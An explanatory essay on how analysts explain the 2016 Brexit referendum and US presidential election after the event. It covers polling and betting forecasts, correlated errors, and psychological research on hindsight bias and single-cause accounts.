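# Explaining a political shock after the event: single-cause stories, hindsight bias and the votes of 2016

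## The referendum and the election of 2016, and what was expected of them

People who explain a vote after the event already know who won, and they can make two errors. They may attribute the result to one factor and treat the rest as detail, which produces a single-cause account. They may also judge the result to have been more likely or more predictable than it seemed beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Both errors were easy to make about the British referendum of 23 June 2016 on membership of the European Union and the American presidential election of 8 November 2016. In both votes, most forecasters expected the losing side to win. Their forecasts are dated, so a reader can compare them with the later explanations.

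### The referendum

The ballot paper asked whether the United Kingdom should remain a member of the European Union or leave it. David Cameron, the Conservative prime minister, campaigned for Remain and announced his resignation the morning after the vote. European Sources Online's *The EU Referendum, 23 June 2016* (2016) gives the Electoral Commission's figures of 17,410,742 votes for Leave (51.9 per cent) and 16,141,241 for Remain (48.1 per cent), on a turnout of 72.2 per cent from an electorate of 46,500,001. Leave won by a margin of 1,269,501 votes, or 3.8 percentage points. Because each voter who switches sides narrows the margin by two votes, the result would have been reversed if 634,751 Leave voters, about 1.4 per cent of the electorate, had voted Remain instead.

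Seven members of the British Polling Council published final polls of voting intention. In the council's later table, they ranged from a Remain lead of 55 to 45 (Populus) to a Leave lead of 51 to 49 (Opinium, the only company to get the winner right). All seven overestimated Remain, by 4.3 points on average, though for three of them the result fell within the usual margin of error of three points either way. John Curtice, the council's president, maintained that the polls had still been right to indicate a close race in which neither side could be sure of winning.

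The record supports Curtice on this, though he was defending his own trade. Ipsos pointed out the day after the vote that 11 of the last 23 polls, all from the final fortnight, had Leave in front, including its own poll of 16 June, which had Leave on 53. For much of the campaign, telephone polls had Remain ahead by about 55 to 45, while internet polls had the two sides level. According to an analysis in The Conversation, people who were confident of a Remain win often seemed to ignore the internet polls, and at least half of the final error came from late changes of method. Several companies changed how they allowed for turnout and undecided voters just before their last poll. Had they kept to their earlier practice, the average would have been 50 to 50 instead of 52 to 48. Ipsos admitted that its own previous treatment of turnout would have produced a two-point Leave lead. Pollsters and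 their colleagues made these reconstructions after they knew the result, and nobody at the time could have been sure which method to trust.

Some forecasters turned the polls into probabilities. At seven in the morning on polling day, the analysts at NCP (2016) gave Remain a 75 per cent chance of winning. Their most likely result was 53 to 47 for Remain, with a 95 per cent interval of eight points either way. That interval implies a typical error of about four points. Leave would win if the forecast overstated Remain's share by more than three points, which is three-quarters of the typical error. If errors follow a bell curve, that happens a little under one time in four, which roughly matches the 75 per cent. Remain's actual share, 48.1 per cent, was well inside the interval. Ipsos had published almost the same forecast, a 26 per cent chance of a Leave win.

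The betting favoured Remain more strongly. Betfair runs an exchange on which customers bet against one another, so its odds translate directly into a probability. On the eve of the vote they gave Remain a 76 per cent chance, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Odds favour ‘remain’ on eve of Brexit vote* (2016). After the last polls were published, the figure was 84 per cent at 5.45 p.m., slightly below the day's high, according to City A.M.'s *Betting odds for Remain have soared to 86 per cent*. It had reached 93.5 per cent when voting ended at 10 p.m. on 23 June, according to a PoliticalBetting retrospective, *Remember this from June 23/24 2016* (2018). Most voters, and even most of those who voted Leave, also expected Remain to win, according to a poll reported by Singh in *Brexit referendum* (2016).

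A poll that YouGov (2016) took during the day, by re-interviewing people it had interviewed the day before, helped push the odds up. It put Remain on 52 and Leave on 48. Joe Twyman, who ran the company's political research, described the figures as close and too early to call definitively, with a Remain victory the more likely outcome. According to PoliticalBetting, the news ran for hours along the bottom of television screens, the pound rose, and Nigel Farage, the leader of the anti-EU party UKIP, conceded defeat. The poll was not an exit poll (a survey of voters as they leave the polling station), but many people trusted it as if it were, because exit polls had been right at the previous three general elections.

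The count then went against the betting odds for hours before the odds moved much. Newcastle's result, shortly before one in the morning, gave Remain a smaller lead than analysts had projected from the city's population, and Sunderland's gave Leave a larger lead than projected. Betfair's customers still made Remain the strong favourite. Leave became favourite just after three, lost that position when the first London results arrived, and soon regained it. *The behaviour of betting and currency markets on the night of the EU referendum* (Auld and Linton, 2017) puts the bets that customers matched on the exchange between ten at night and five in the morning at about £51 million.

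Not everyone accepts that the referendum result was hard to foresee. A piece republished from the university blog British Politics and Policy at LSE (2016) argues that observers might not have been surprised if they had put the polls into a statistical model of opinion that allowed for differences between companies and between telephone and internet polls, instead of reading headline figures one at a time. The point about method is fair, and the gap between the two kinds of poll was easy to see. But the piece appeared on 12 July. A model that separates good polls from bad ones needs a standard for judging them, and by July everyone could use the referendum result. In June the best reading of the evidence was a modest advantage for Remain with a real chance of losing, and the forecasts that stayed closest to the polls were about that cautious.

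### The election

A US presidential candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win a majority. These votes are divided among the states, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to the candidate who finishes first there. In 2016 Donald Trump, the Republican, won states worth 306 electoral votes and Hillary Clinton, the Democrat, won states worth 232, though a few electors later broke their pledges. Clinton won the national popular vote by 2.1 percentage points.

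Trump's victory depended on three states in the industrial north, all of which had voted Democratic in the previous six presidential elections. He won Michigan by 10,704 votes, Wisconsin by 22,748 and Pennsylvania by 44,292. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues), the report of a committee that the American Association for Public Opinion Research set up to examine the polls, gives the combined margin as 77,744 votes, or 0.56 per cent of the more than 13.8 million cast there. The three states had 46 electoral votes between them. Clinton would have won the presidency by 278 to 260 with all three, but she would have lost with any two, since Trump would still have had exactly 270 without Michigan and Pennsylvania. She would have carried all three if 38,875 Trump voters had switched to her, 5,353 of them in Michigan, 11,375 in Wisconsin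 and 22,147 in Pennsylvania.

The national polls did well, together putting Clinton ahead by 3.2 points, about one point more than her actual lead. *An Evaluation of the 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the committee's work, found that the final national polls missed the lead by an average of 2.2 points in either direction, half the average of 4.4 since 1936. After errors in opposite directions cancelled out, the polls overstated Clinton's lead by 1.3 points. In 2012 they had underestimated Barack Obama's lead by 2.4 points, but he won anyway. *19 Things We Learned from the 2016 Election* (2017), by the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Julia Azari, put the 2016 error at about 2 points of Clinton's share of the two-party vote, since she was expected to get 52 or 53 per cent and received 51. Each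 point of share equals two points of lead, so this is a larger error than Kennedy and colleagues found, but Gelman and Azari still thought it no great embarrassment.

The state polls did worse, though they had never shown a safe race. In eight states, with 107 electoral votes among them, the average poll lead was three points or less. If every state had gone the way of its final RealClearPolitics polling average, Clinton would have won by 272 electoral votes to 266, and any one of her states with at least four electoral votes would have been enough to give Trump the win. The polls' mistake was to show Clinton narrowly ahead in the three northern states.

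Kennedy and colleagues found good evidence for two causes of that polling error. First, about 13 per cent of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week, and they went for Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in the other two states. Second, many state pollsters sampled too many college graduates, who favoured Clinton, and did not correct for it.

Although the polls were this close, forecasters put Clinton's chance of winning at about 90 per cent, with estimates ranging from 71 to over 99. News stories added to the impression that she would win by describing early voting in Florida and North Carolina as good for her, but Trump won both states. The result shocked even Trump's own pollsters. Forecasts that left the polls out were much less definite. Political scientists have long predicted elections from what they call the fundamentals, chiefly the growth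 of incomes and how long a party has held the White House. Gelman's version predicted that Clinton would get 52 per cent of the two-party vote, and a similar model by Drew Linzer predicted 49, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points. As Gelman and Azari remark, such models really predicted that nobody would win by a landslide.

### Why 71 per cent and 99 per cent failed differently

A 71 per cent chance for Clinton left Trump with 29 per cent, slightly more than the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses, so his win was not strong evidence that the forecast was wrong. A single election could not show whether the right figure was 71, 60 or 80. A 99 per cent forecast implied that Trump would win only once in a hundred such elections. Either something very unlikely had happened or the forecaster had made a mistake, and in this case other people could find the mistake.

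The 99 per cent came from Sam Wang, a neuroscientist who ran a forecasting site and afterwards blamed the polls. Gelman and Azari disagree. They argue that an error of that size was normal by past standards, and that Wang had made no allowance for errors that most pollsters share. Shared errors can greatly change a forecast. In a made-up example, twenty polls of a thousand people each put a candidate on 51 per cent. Random sampling gives each poll a typical error of about 1.6 points, and averaging the twenty reduces this to about 0.35. The candidate's lead of one point above half is then nearly three typical errors, so a forecaster who considers only sampling error will give a probability of more than 99 per cent. But if all twenty companies reach too many graduates, or miss the same late swing, averaging does not reduce the resulting error, because every poll leans the same way. If shared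 errors of this sort are typically 2 points, the lead is only half a typical error, and the same polls give a probability of about 69 per cent.

The same thing happens across states. If a candidate has an 80 per cent chance in each of three states and the errors are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If one common error moves all three together, the chance is 20 per cent. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a study of the 2024 election by Chernov and colleagues in which ignoring the link between states could make a win probability wrong by more than ten percentage points.

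British bettors seem to have made the mistake too. The referendum count came in from 382 areas. If Newcastle and Sunderland both went further towards Leave than expected, the most likely reason was that the expectations were wrong nationally, so the hundreds of areas still to report would probably do the same. Auld and Linton built a model that updated the chance of a Leave win as each area reported, and compared it with prices on the night. Both the betting market and the currency market lagged behind the results, the currency market more so. In a later summary for CERF, a finance research centre at Cambridge, Auld writes that prices behaved as if national polling error accounted for only 1 per cent of the variation in the results, and that a "bubble for remain" lasted well into the night. Auld and Linton fitted their model afterwards, which calls for some caution, but they started from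 area-by-area expectations that the election analyst Chris Hanretty had published before the vote, which traders could also have used.

There is less evidence on how readers come to treat a high probability as a certainty. Kennedy and colleagues believe that the forecasts of about 90 per cent helped to fix the idea of Clinton as a "shoo-in", but they call the effect on turnout unknown. Gelman and Azari think people have trouble with probabilities in general, and would rather Clinton's standing had been reported as 52 per cent of the two-party vote, plus or minus 2. None of these claims rests on an experiment. One possible cause is that readers confuse a probability with a vote share. The NCP forecast for the referendum gave both a 75 per cent chance and a 53 per cent share. A reader who mistook the 75 for a share of the vote would expect a rout, while 53, plus or minus eight points, suggests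 the close contest that took place.

Caveats also get lost when a forecast is repeated. On the night of the referendum, Twyman said that Remain was slightly ahead, but that the race was close and it was too early to be definite. Television captions carried only the first part, and bettors who saw it pushed the odds of a Remain win past nine in ten. Nechepurenko adds that a public probability can become a reference point, which journalists and donors use because they know others are using it. This argument concerns later and larger betting markets, and it applies only if the price holds steady and people trust it.

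The high forecasts affected how people explained the result. Someone who had taken 90 per cent to mean certainty felt in November that the impossible had happened and wanted an equally extraordinary cause, while a person who had given the result a one-in-four chance had much less to explain.

### Cummings's description, and the terms

The best-known account of what happens next is *How the Brexit referendum was won* (January 2017) by Dominic Cummings, who directed Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the European Union. He wrote that political analysts compete to tell simple stories around one big factor, such as immigration or a populist tide, because they feel that a big event must have a big cause. Confirmation bias then makes evidence that pointed towards the actual result look stronger than it did before. Soon analysts, including some who had repeatedly argued the opposite,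 think no other result was possible: "Brexit had to happen. Trump had to win." People who were quite wrong persuade themselves that they were mostly right.

The idea that the result depended on a few people's decisions flatters Cummings, who made some of them, and several of his examples of how Leave could have lost involve losing his own colleagues or allies. He writes that observers take winners' arguments too seriously, that winners treat victory as proof of whatever they already believed, as he thinks Cameron did after the 2015 general election, and that he may be fooling himself in the same way. He denies that Vote Leave's campaign explains the result, and lists its failures at length. Very large poll leads made Ronald Reagan's re-election in 1984 and Tony Blair's in 2001 clear long before anyone voted, and he accepts that campaigning could not have changed who won. So he objects to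 calling the results of close votes inevitable, and people with no campaign to defend partly agree. Gelman and Azari observe that if Clinton had received the expected 52 per cent of the two-party vote instead of 51, nearly half the voters would still have rejected her. Almost as many facts would then have supported an explanation of why America rejected her, even though she would have been president.

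If a bank analyst wrote on 22 June that Leave had a 25 per cent chance, *hindsight bias* could take three forms once the result was known. The analyst might remember in September having written 40 per cent, which is *memory distortion*. (Cummings, who kept no diary, reports catching his own memory running separate episodes together.) The analyst might also think that Leave had to win, which is *inevitability*, or that anyone who looked properly could have known, which is *foreseeability*. An event can be inevitable without being foreseeable. For example, a bridge with a hidden crack may be bound to fall even though no inspector could have found the crack.

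Suppose the analyst looks up the old note, sees the 25 percent, and says that a sensible person should have given Leave a 45 percent chance. This 20-point rise is the *hindsight shift*. Some of it may be justified, because the analyst learned from the result that pollsters had been finding too many Remain voters. Separating that part from the rest is one of the harder problems in the subject.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek, notice and trust evidence that fits what one already believes. An analyst who is sure that immigration decided the referendum tends to remember the voters who mentioned it and forget those who talked about hospitals. Cummings gives an example of a *single-cause account*. The broadcaster Andrew Marr wrote in October 2016 that Britain voted to leave because so many people had been left behind for so long and despised the political elites. He set aside clever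 tactics and bad polling as reasons.

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, for example that Remain would have won if the vote had taken place in May. A *but-for cause* is a factor without which the result would have been different, if everything else had stayed the same. When a committee votes five to four, each of the five members in the majority is a but-for cause of the decision. A close referendum or election can also have several but-for causes, so an analyst who proves that one factor was decisive has not shown that it was the only decisive factor, or the largest.

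Explaining either vote takes several steps, and an error in an early one spoils those that follow. The analyst first has to find out what people believed before the result, using records from the time, because experiments on hindsight give good reason to distrust recollection. The next steps are to ask how far the result should change the estimate of how likely it was, and to decide what has to be explained: the winner, the size of the win, or the gap between the result and the forecasts. The analyst then has to estimate how many votes one factor could have changed and compare that number with the margins of 1,269,501 and 77,744. After that, analysts have to test their own preferred explanation and judge whether another result was possible, which involves examining Cummings's claims about particular people and decisions. Conclusions about 2016, or about votes like it, have to wait until these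 steps are done.

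## Finding out what people believed before the result

To find out what people expected in June or November 2016, an analyst can ask them or look up what they wrote at the time. Asking is easier but gives worse answers. Cummings had no diary to consult and could not reconstruct what he had thought during the campaign, though he was writing only about six months after the vote. Psychologists have tested this kind of memory since the early 1970s, and their experiments show which way recollections drift and roughly how far. They also show that people can misremember an old forecast and still be honest about having been surprised.

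### One war with four endings

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the founding experiment on hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave, and the mountains suited their raids. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains and suffered a string of minor defeats. The passage stopped before the end of the war, and each student assigned probabilities adding up to 100 per cent to four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different ending as the real outcome, so three of these groups read something false.

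These are the average probabilities, in per cent, from the English-speaking students, with 20 people in each group:

| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

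Fischhoff repeated the test with Hebrew-speaking students, with an account of a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy cases, making 24 comparisons. In every one, being told an ending raised the probability people gave it, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Hearing the ending roughly doubled its odds, and the effect was larger for endings that had looked unlikely. If the odds doubled, an analyst who had given Leave a 25 per cent chance (odds of one to three) would move to 40 per cent (two to three).

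That is a milder change than "Brexit had to happen" suggests. Only 2.1 per cent of the students who read an ending rated it 100 per cent likely, and most still thought events could have gone another way. But they had spent less than half an hour on a page about strangers, whereas a political commentator has months to build a case for readers who want a firm one.

The ending that students read also affected which facts they thought mattered. They rated the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. The statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 4.3 among Hebrew-speaking students who had read no ending, 5.8 among those who read that the British won, and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event,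 of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Cummings complained that commentators on the referendum also judged which facts mattered in light of the result.

Raising the probability of an ending after learning it need not be a mistake, because the ending can teach a reader something about the war, though how much it should teach is a separate question. Fischhoff therefore ran two more experiments in which the students' answers could be right or wrong. He told 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as they would have done without knowing it. They still gave the reported ending 9.2 points more than people who did not know it. He then asked 94 students to guess what other students, who had not been told, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points too high. Both errors were almost as large as the original effect.

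Later researchers have mostly, though not always, found the same thing. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. The one recorded as a success (Chen et al., 2021) had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending. The effect size was 0.60, meaning that the average answers with and without knowledge of the ending differed by 0.6 of a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, about 73 per cent of people who know the ending give it a higher probability than the average person who does not. The same team repeated a 1977 experiment on judgements about the future with 608 participants, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives an effect size of 0.40. The two recorded failures, from 2024 and 2025, both added a measure of depressive symptoms, and the 2025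 team concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well. Together, these results suggest that the effect is probably real but less dependable than textbooks imply.

*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022) reports an experiment that bears on Fischhoff's claim that people cannot undo what they have learned. People who answered with hindsight gave the actual outcome 58.9 per cent on average. When the experimenters then asked the same people to answer from foresight, the average fell to 49.2. The drop was about as large as the usual bias, so these participants could set the outcome aside when asked. Part of the effect in other experiments may therefore come from how people understand the question. This gives interviewers a reason to word the question precisely ("What would you have said on 22 June, before any result?"). It does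 not help much with a column written in October, because nobody asked the columnist to set the result aside.

### Remembering one's own forecast

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the field, describes two ways to measure the bias. In a *hypothetical design*, people who know the outcome say what they would have predicted, and the researcher compares their answers with those of people who do not know it. This design resembles the position of someone who never made a forecast and now says the result was easy to see. The Gurkha experiments in which people were told to ignore the ending used it. In a *memory design*, people make a prediction, learn the outcome, and then try to recall what they predicted, which resembles the position of a pundit who made a forecast.

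The first memory experiment used President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students beforehand to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, for example that Nixon would meet Mao at least once, or that the Americans and Soviets would agree on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months after the trip, they unexpectedly asked the same students to give the same probabilities again or, if they had forgotten them, the ones they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened. Only about half of the original participants were in class for the second round, but some others replied by post, and 119 people completed both rounds.

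Two-thirds of the students misremembered their earlier probabilities mostly in the direction of hindsight. The pattern was stronger for events they believed had happened, where three-quarters recalled giving higher probabilities than they really had. For events they believed had not happened, 57 per cent recalled giving lower ones, which is hardly more than chance would produce. The bias probably grew with time. For events believed to have happened, 67 per cent of students showed it after two weeks and 84 per cent after some months, though a difference of that size could just about be luck in samples this small.

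Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines relating the probability students first gave an event to the probability they typically recalled giving it. For an event first given 20 per cent, the lines give a recalled figure of about 61 per cent if the student later believed that it had happened, and about 20 per cent if the student believed that it had not. Some points on these lines are based on few answers, so 61 is a rough number, but the gap between the two lines is wide over most of the range.

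When the students forgot their original estimates, they also forgot how often they had been surprised. In their view, ten per cent of the events they had given no chance of happening did happen. Yet they remembered giving almost every event that happened a probability of at least 30 per cent. Fischhoff and Beyth describe how this hinders learning from experience. A forecaster gives an event a 30 per cent chance, is surprised when it happens, and remembers having said 50. The forecaster resolves to prepare better for events with even odds, and is just as surprised by the next 30 per cent event. Similarly, somebody who gave Trump a 29 per cent chance in November 2016 but remembers 45 has lost an opportunity to learn that events with a 29 per cent chance happen quite often.

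Writing a forecast down protects against hindsight bias only if the forecaster keeps the note and rereads it. In the Nixon study, writing predictions down did not help by itself. Another 64 students, who had made no predictions, said afterwards what they would have predicted. Their answers leaned towards the known events about as much as the recollections of students who had written down predictions months earlier.

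The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes the Nixon experiment in a book for intelligence analysts and says that it matches their experience. The Center also says that analysts rarely appear very surprised by events, "or allow themselves to appear" so. Anyone paid to understand politics has the same motive to hide surprise, which affects what they say in public whether or not their memory has changed.

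### Evidence from elections

Elections suit this research well because the outcome is public and has a date. *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) summarises some forty years of election studies, whose results vary. Leary (1982) found that the vote shares people said they would have predicted for the 1980 American presidential election shifted slightly towards the result. Fischer and Budescu found the same for the Israeli parliamentary election of 1992. Blank, Fischer and Erdfelder (2003) used a memory design for the German parliamentary election of 1998 and a state election in 2000, and found the same bias in the party vote shares that people recalled predicting. Synodinos questioned one group of students the day before the 1982 election for governor of Hawaii and another group two days after it. The groups' estimates of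 the vote shares did not differ, but the second group was more confident, and its estimates of the chance of winning had moved towards the result for only one of the three candidates.

When a race is close, a small error in remembering a forecast vote share can noticeably change the implied chance of winning. Someone who remembers NCP's forecast of 53 per cent for Remain as 51 per cent is off by only two points, but with the same typical error of four points, Remain's chance falls from about three in four to about three in five.

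Tykocinski's study of the 1999 Israeli prime ministerial election is harder to interpret. Before the vote, students rated each candidate's chances from zero to ten. Afterwards they looked back and rated those chances again in the light of the result. Their ratings moved towards the actual outcome, whichever candidate they had voted for. But telling people to consider the result encourages them to use what they have learned, so the change shows how inevitable the result had come to seem, not that the students had forgotten their earlier ratings.

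The Taiwanese study by Chen and colleagues asked people to predict vote shares in the six big mayoral races of 2014, between one and 23 days before the election, and to recall their predictions five to ten weeks after it. Twenty-four people completed both rounds. According to the abstract, 88 per cent of them showed hindsight bias, meaning that 21 of the 24 recalled at least one of their six predictions as closer to the result than it had been. If memory had no bias, and a recalled number was equally likely to match the original prediction, be closer to the result or be further from it, the chance of at least one of the six being closer would be one minus two-thirds to the sixth power, or 91 per cent. On the same assumption, a third of all recollections would err towards the result, and in the study 38 per cent did.

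The average shift of 7.75 points also appears to include only the cases where people erred towards the result, so it would be above zero whether or not there was a bias. The study does not report how many recollections moved away from the result, which readers need to know to judge whether memories leaned towards it. In the 19 participants with usable brain scans, erring towards the result was associated with more activity in frontal regions that earlier research had linked to updating beliefs. That fits the idea that people rebuild a forgotten forecast from what they now know, but 19 people are too few to settle the question, and the older memory experiments are better evidence.

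It is unclear whether expertise reduces hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that a 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less bias, but that a larger one from 2004, which defined experts more strictly, found no link. In a study of the 2012 American election, Calvillo and Rutchick concluded that political knowledge reduces memory distortion. Tetlock (1998), a political psychologist, found that experts readily said history had nearly gone differently when this helped defend a failed forecast, but rejected such near misses when they threatened their view of the past. Such experts can remember a forecast perfectly and still think it was almost right.

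### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability can move in opposite directions

Early researchers treated hindsight bias as one thing. Since about 2008, many have separated memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability, and *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) shows why the separation matters. The researchers played recordings of 16 everyday situations, on topics such as health, travel and family, to 46 people aged 18 to 30 and 45 people aged 64 to 90. After each recording, the listeners rated from 0 to 100 how well they expected things to turn out, how far the outcome was already determined, and how far they knew what it would be. About ten to fifteen minutes later, they heard all the stories again, this time with good or bad endings. They rated again how far the outcome had been determined before the ending and how far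 they had known what it would be, and tried to recall their original expectations.

Recalled expectations moved 7.2 points towards the endings, which is ordinary hindsight bias. But ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points and ratings of inevitability by 8.5, and both fell further after bad endings. So in the same session, the same people misremembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, and also said that they had not seen it coming and that it had not been bound to happen.

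Interviewers cannot assume that people who say the 2016 result surprised them accurately remember what they had predicted. A strategist who says "I was astonished" may not think the result was inevitable or foreseeable, but their memory of having put Leave at 45 per cent may still be wrong.

Surprise affects each part of hindsight bias differently. It works against foreseeability, because people who remember being startled can hardly claim to have known. Its effect on inevitability depends on the explanations people find. Surprise makes them look for reasons, and Roese and Vohs conclude from many studies that a surprising outcome increases hindsight bias only if people find an explanation that makes sense. Groß and Bayen gave their listeners no explanations, and they think this is why inevitability fell. Memory distortion seems to depend less on surprise than on how well people remember their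 original judgement. Older listeners distorted their memories of what they had expected more than younger ones did, and among the older listeners, those who remembered fewer of the stories distorted more.

Learning about a subject in general can also distort people's memory of their earlier opinions. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023) reports that people shifted their recalled estimates even when the facts they had learned were about other objects of the same kind, and that this shift went along with better estimates for new objects. The same process may therefore distort memories of old opinions and improve current ones. If that carries over to politics, an analyst who learns from the Wisconsin result will judge the next Midwestern race better but remember less accurately what anyone expected of the last one.

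Motives also affect the parts of hindsight bias. People who had some control over a bad outcome tend to say that nobody could have foreseen it, which spares them blame. Bystanders tend to say that it was foreseeable, and Roese and Vohs count people who watch their side lose an election as bystanders. Disappointment can also make a defeat seem inevitable, since a loss that nobody could have prevented is easier to bear. Supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu, who lost the 1999 election, showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. By this reasoning, one would expect a defeated campaign manager to say that the result was unforeseeable and a defeated voter to say that it was inevitable. An analyst who collected both statements as evidence about June 2016 would learn mainly about the speakers.

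In *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes*, Li, Guo and Hwang (2025) questioned 84 players from two Korean university teams an hour before a match and four days after it. All the players had predicted that their own team would win. Afterwards, the winners recalled having been about one point more confident than they were, and the losers recalled having been less confident, by about three points among those who had played. These changes are small, and one would expect campaign staff's memories to shift in the same directions. Mood may also matter. In *Hindsight bias in depression*, people with more depressive symptoms judged bad outcomes, and only bad ones, to have been more foreseeable and more inevitable, the reverse of the pattern among listeners in the 2021 study.

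Researchers disagree about how the parts of hindsight bias relate. Groß and Bayen treat them as independent, so any of them can occur alone. Roese and Vohs arrange them in levels, with memory at the bottom and foreseeability at the top, and argue that people who believe they knew the result also come to believe it had to happen. They concede that little evidence supports this arrangement so far. Independence is the safer working assumption for an analyst because it requires checking each claim separately.

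### How an explanation makes a result seem inevitable

A person who has just learned a surprising result knows the outcome and many earlier facts. Fischhoff compared explaining such a result to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where one could have got lost coming in. Li and colleagues describe a more recent form of this idea, causal model theory, in which people link the starting conditions to the outcome by a chain of causes and then assume the chain was at work all along. Because each step seems to lead to the next, the outcome seems to follow from the starting conditions.

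If this is right, the kind of cause should matter. Someone could have reasoned forward to the outcome from a solid cause, such as an army's superior discipline, but not from a freak storm. Roese and Vohs cite Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie (1991), among others, for the finding that outcomes with a straightforward causal explanation produce more hindsight bias than ambiguous ones. A good story with a beginning, middle and end has a similar effect. Immigration, deindustrialisation and contempt for elites work well as solid causes of the votes of 2016 because they had existed for years, while a decision taken in a meeting or a pollster's late change of method works badly. Someone who explains the referendum by the condition of left-behind towns, as Andrew Marr did, will therefore tend to find the result more inevitable than someone who explains it by a handful of accidents, even if the two agree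 on every fact and would have made the same forecast on 22 June.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes, as Roese and Vohs report, traced the error to how people reason about causes. Before an event, people readily accept that many causes could lead to many outcomes, but afterwards they start from the one outcome that happened and ask what led to it, ignoring the others that the same causes might have produced. Left-behind towns, for example, could have been followed by a Leave win, a narrow Remain win or a low turnout, but when people consider only the Leave win, it seems to be the only effect the towns could have had.

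Hindsight bias depends on how easily people think of reasons for a result, as well as on what the reasons are. In several experiments, some participants had to give two reasons for what had happened and others had to give ten. Those who gave two showed more hindsight bias, because two reasons come easily and people take the ease as a sign that the result was likely. Ten are hard to find, which makes the result seem doubtful. The effect reverses when people list reasons why something else might have happened, which matters for methods that ask them to imagine alternatives. A single-cause account needs only one reason, usually the first that comes to mind.

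A neat cause makes a result seem inevitable. According to Roese and Vohs, people who feel that a result was obvious then stop looking for further causes and exaggerate the one they have. This does not prove that neat causes are false.

### Which records to use, and for what

People's memories of what they expected shift towards the result, so the analyst needs documents written before it was known. The best are dated, numerical forecasts, such as NCP's for the referendum or the published estimates of Clinton's chance of winning.

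Market prices also need a date, and for the referendum they need an hour. Writers can accurately quote Betfair's 93.5 per cent for Remain at the close of voting to make the result look astonishing, or the 76 per cent from the eve of the vote to make it look foreseeable. The right time depends on the question under study. An analyst who wants to know what informed people expected before any votes were counted or any rumours spread should use the eve-of-vote price, because the YouGov poll taken on the day pushed later prices up. The source also matters. A newspaper printed the 76 per cent figure at the time, but the 93.5 per cent figure comes from an article published two years later and needs checking against the exchange's own log. Prices also reflect only the opinions of people with money on the outcome.

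Newspaper columns cover many more people but are harder to use, because most contain no number. A columnist who wrote in May that Leave had "a real chance" can claim credit for the result, and could have claimed equal credit for sounding cautious if Remain had won. A workable test is to ask what result would have made the column wrong. If none would have, the column is evidence of a mood but not a forecast. The test works best on everything a columnist wrote in the period, because someone who wrote twenty pieces on the campaign will usually have written, and will remember, one that suits the outcome.

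Private polls and internal memos should be the most valuable sources, because campaigns act on them, but campaigns choose which ones to release. These records can also correct public claims. Trump's pollsters were shocked by his win, so his campaign's confident public statements are poor evidence of what its staff believed. A winning campaign has an incentive to publish an internal poll that showed it ahead and withhold those that did not, so a single leaked poll is weak evidence without the dated series it came from.

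This selection problem extends beyond private polls. Even when analysts use genuine, dated documents instead of memory, hindsight can affect which ones they choose, because they already know the result. Ipsos, for example, accurately noted that 11 of the last 23 polls had Leave ahead, but it did so the day after the vote. Analysts can guard against this by defining the set before reading the contents, such as all final polls by members of the British Polling Council, or every forecast that a named list of newspapers printed in the week before the vote. The rule should leave no room to add a forecaster who turned out to be right but whom nobody was listening to at the time.

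Where no document records what people expected, their actions can serve as evidence. Nigel Farage conceded defeat on the night of the referendum, and traders bought pounds. People who risk a loss by acting usually reveal what they expect, although a concession can also be a tactic.

A person's own dated forecast shows whether their memory of what they believed has shifted. Other people's forecasts largely settle whether the result was foreseeable, because the claim that any sensible observer could have known looks weak when most sensible observers put the chance at one in four. No document from June 2016 can show whether the result was inevitable, because that depends on what else could have happened, which the people writing at the time did not know.

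### Signs of hindsight in a text

Most readers don't have the old forecasts to hand when they read an explanation, so they have to judge it by its wording. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) includes a codebook for marking manipulative features in news articles, which lists signs of hindsight bias. The most obvious are phrases such as "it was always clear that", "anyone could have seen this coming" and "it was inevitable". Another is blame that assumes foresight ("they should have known"). The hardest to spot is selective use of early warnings, in which a writer quotes the people who turned out to be right and leaves out the uncertainty around them. Under the codebook, a text that says analysts had been divided and the critics proved correct does not count as hindsight bias, because it acknowledges the earlier doubt.

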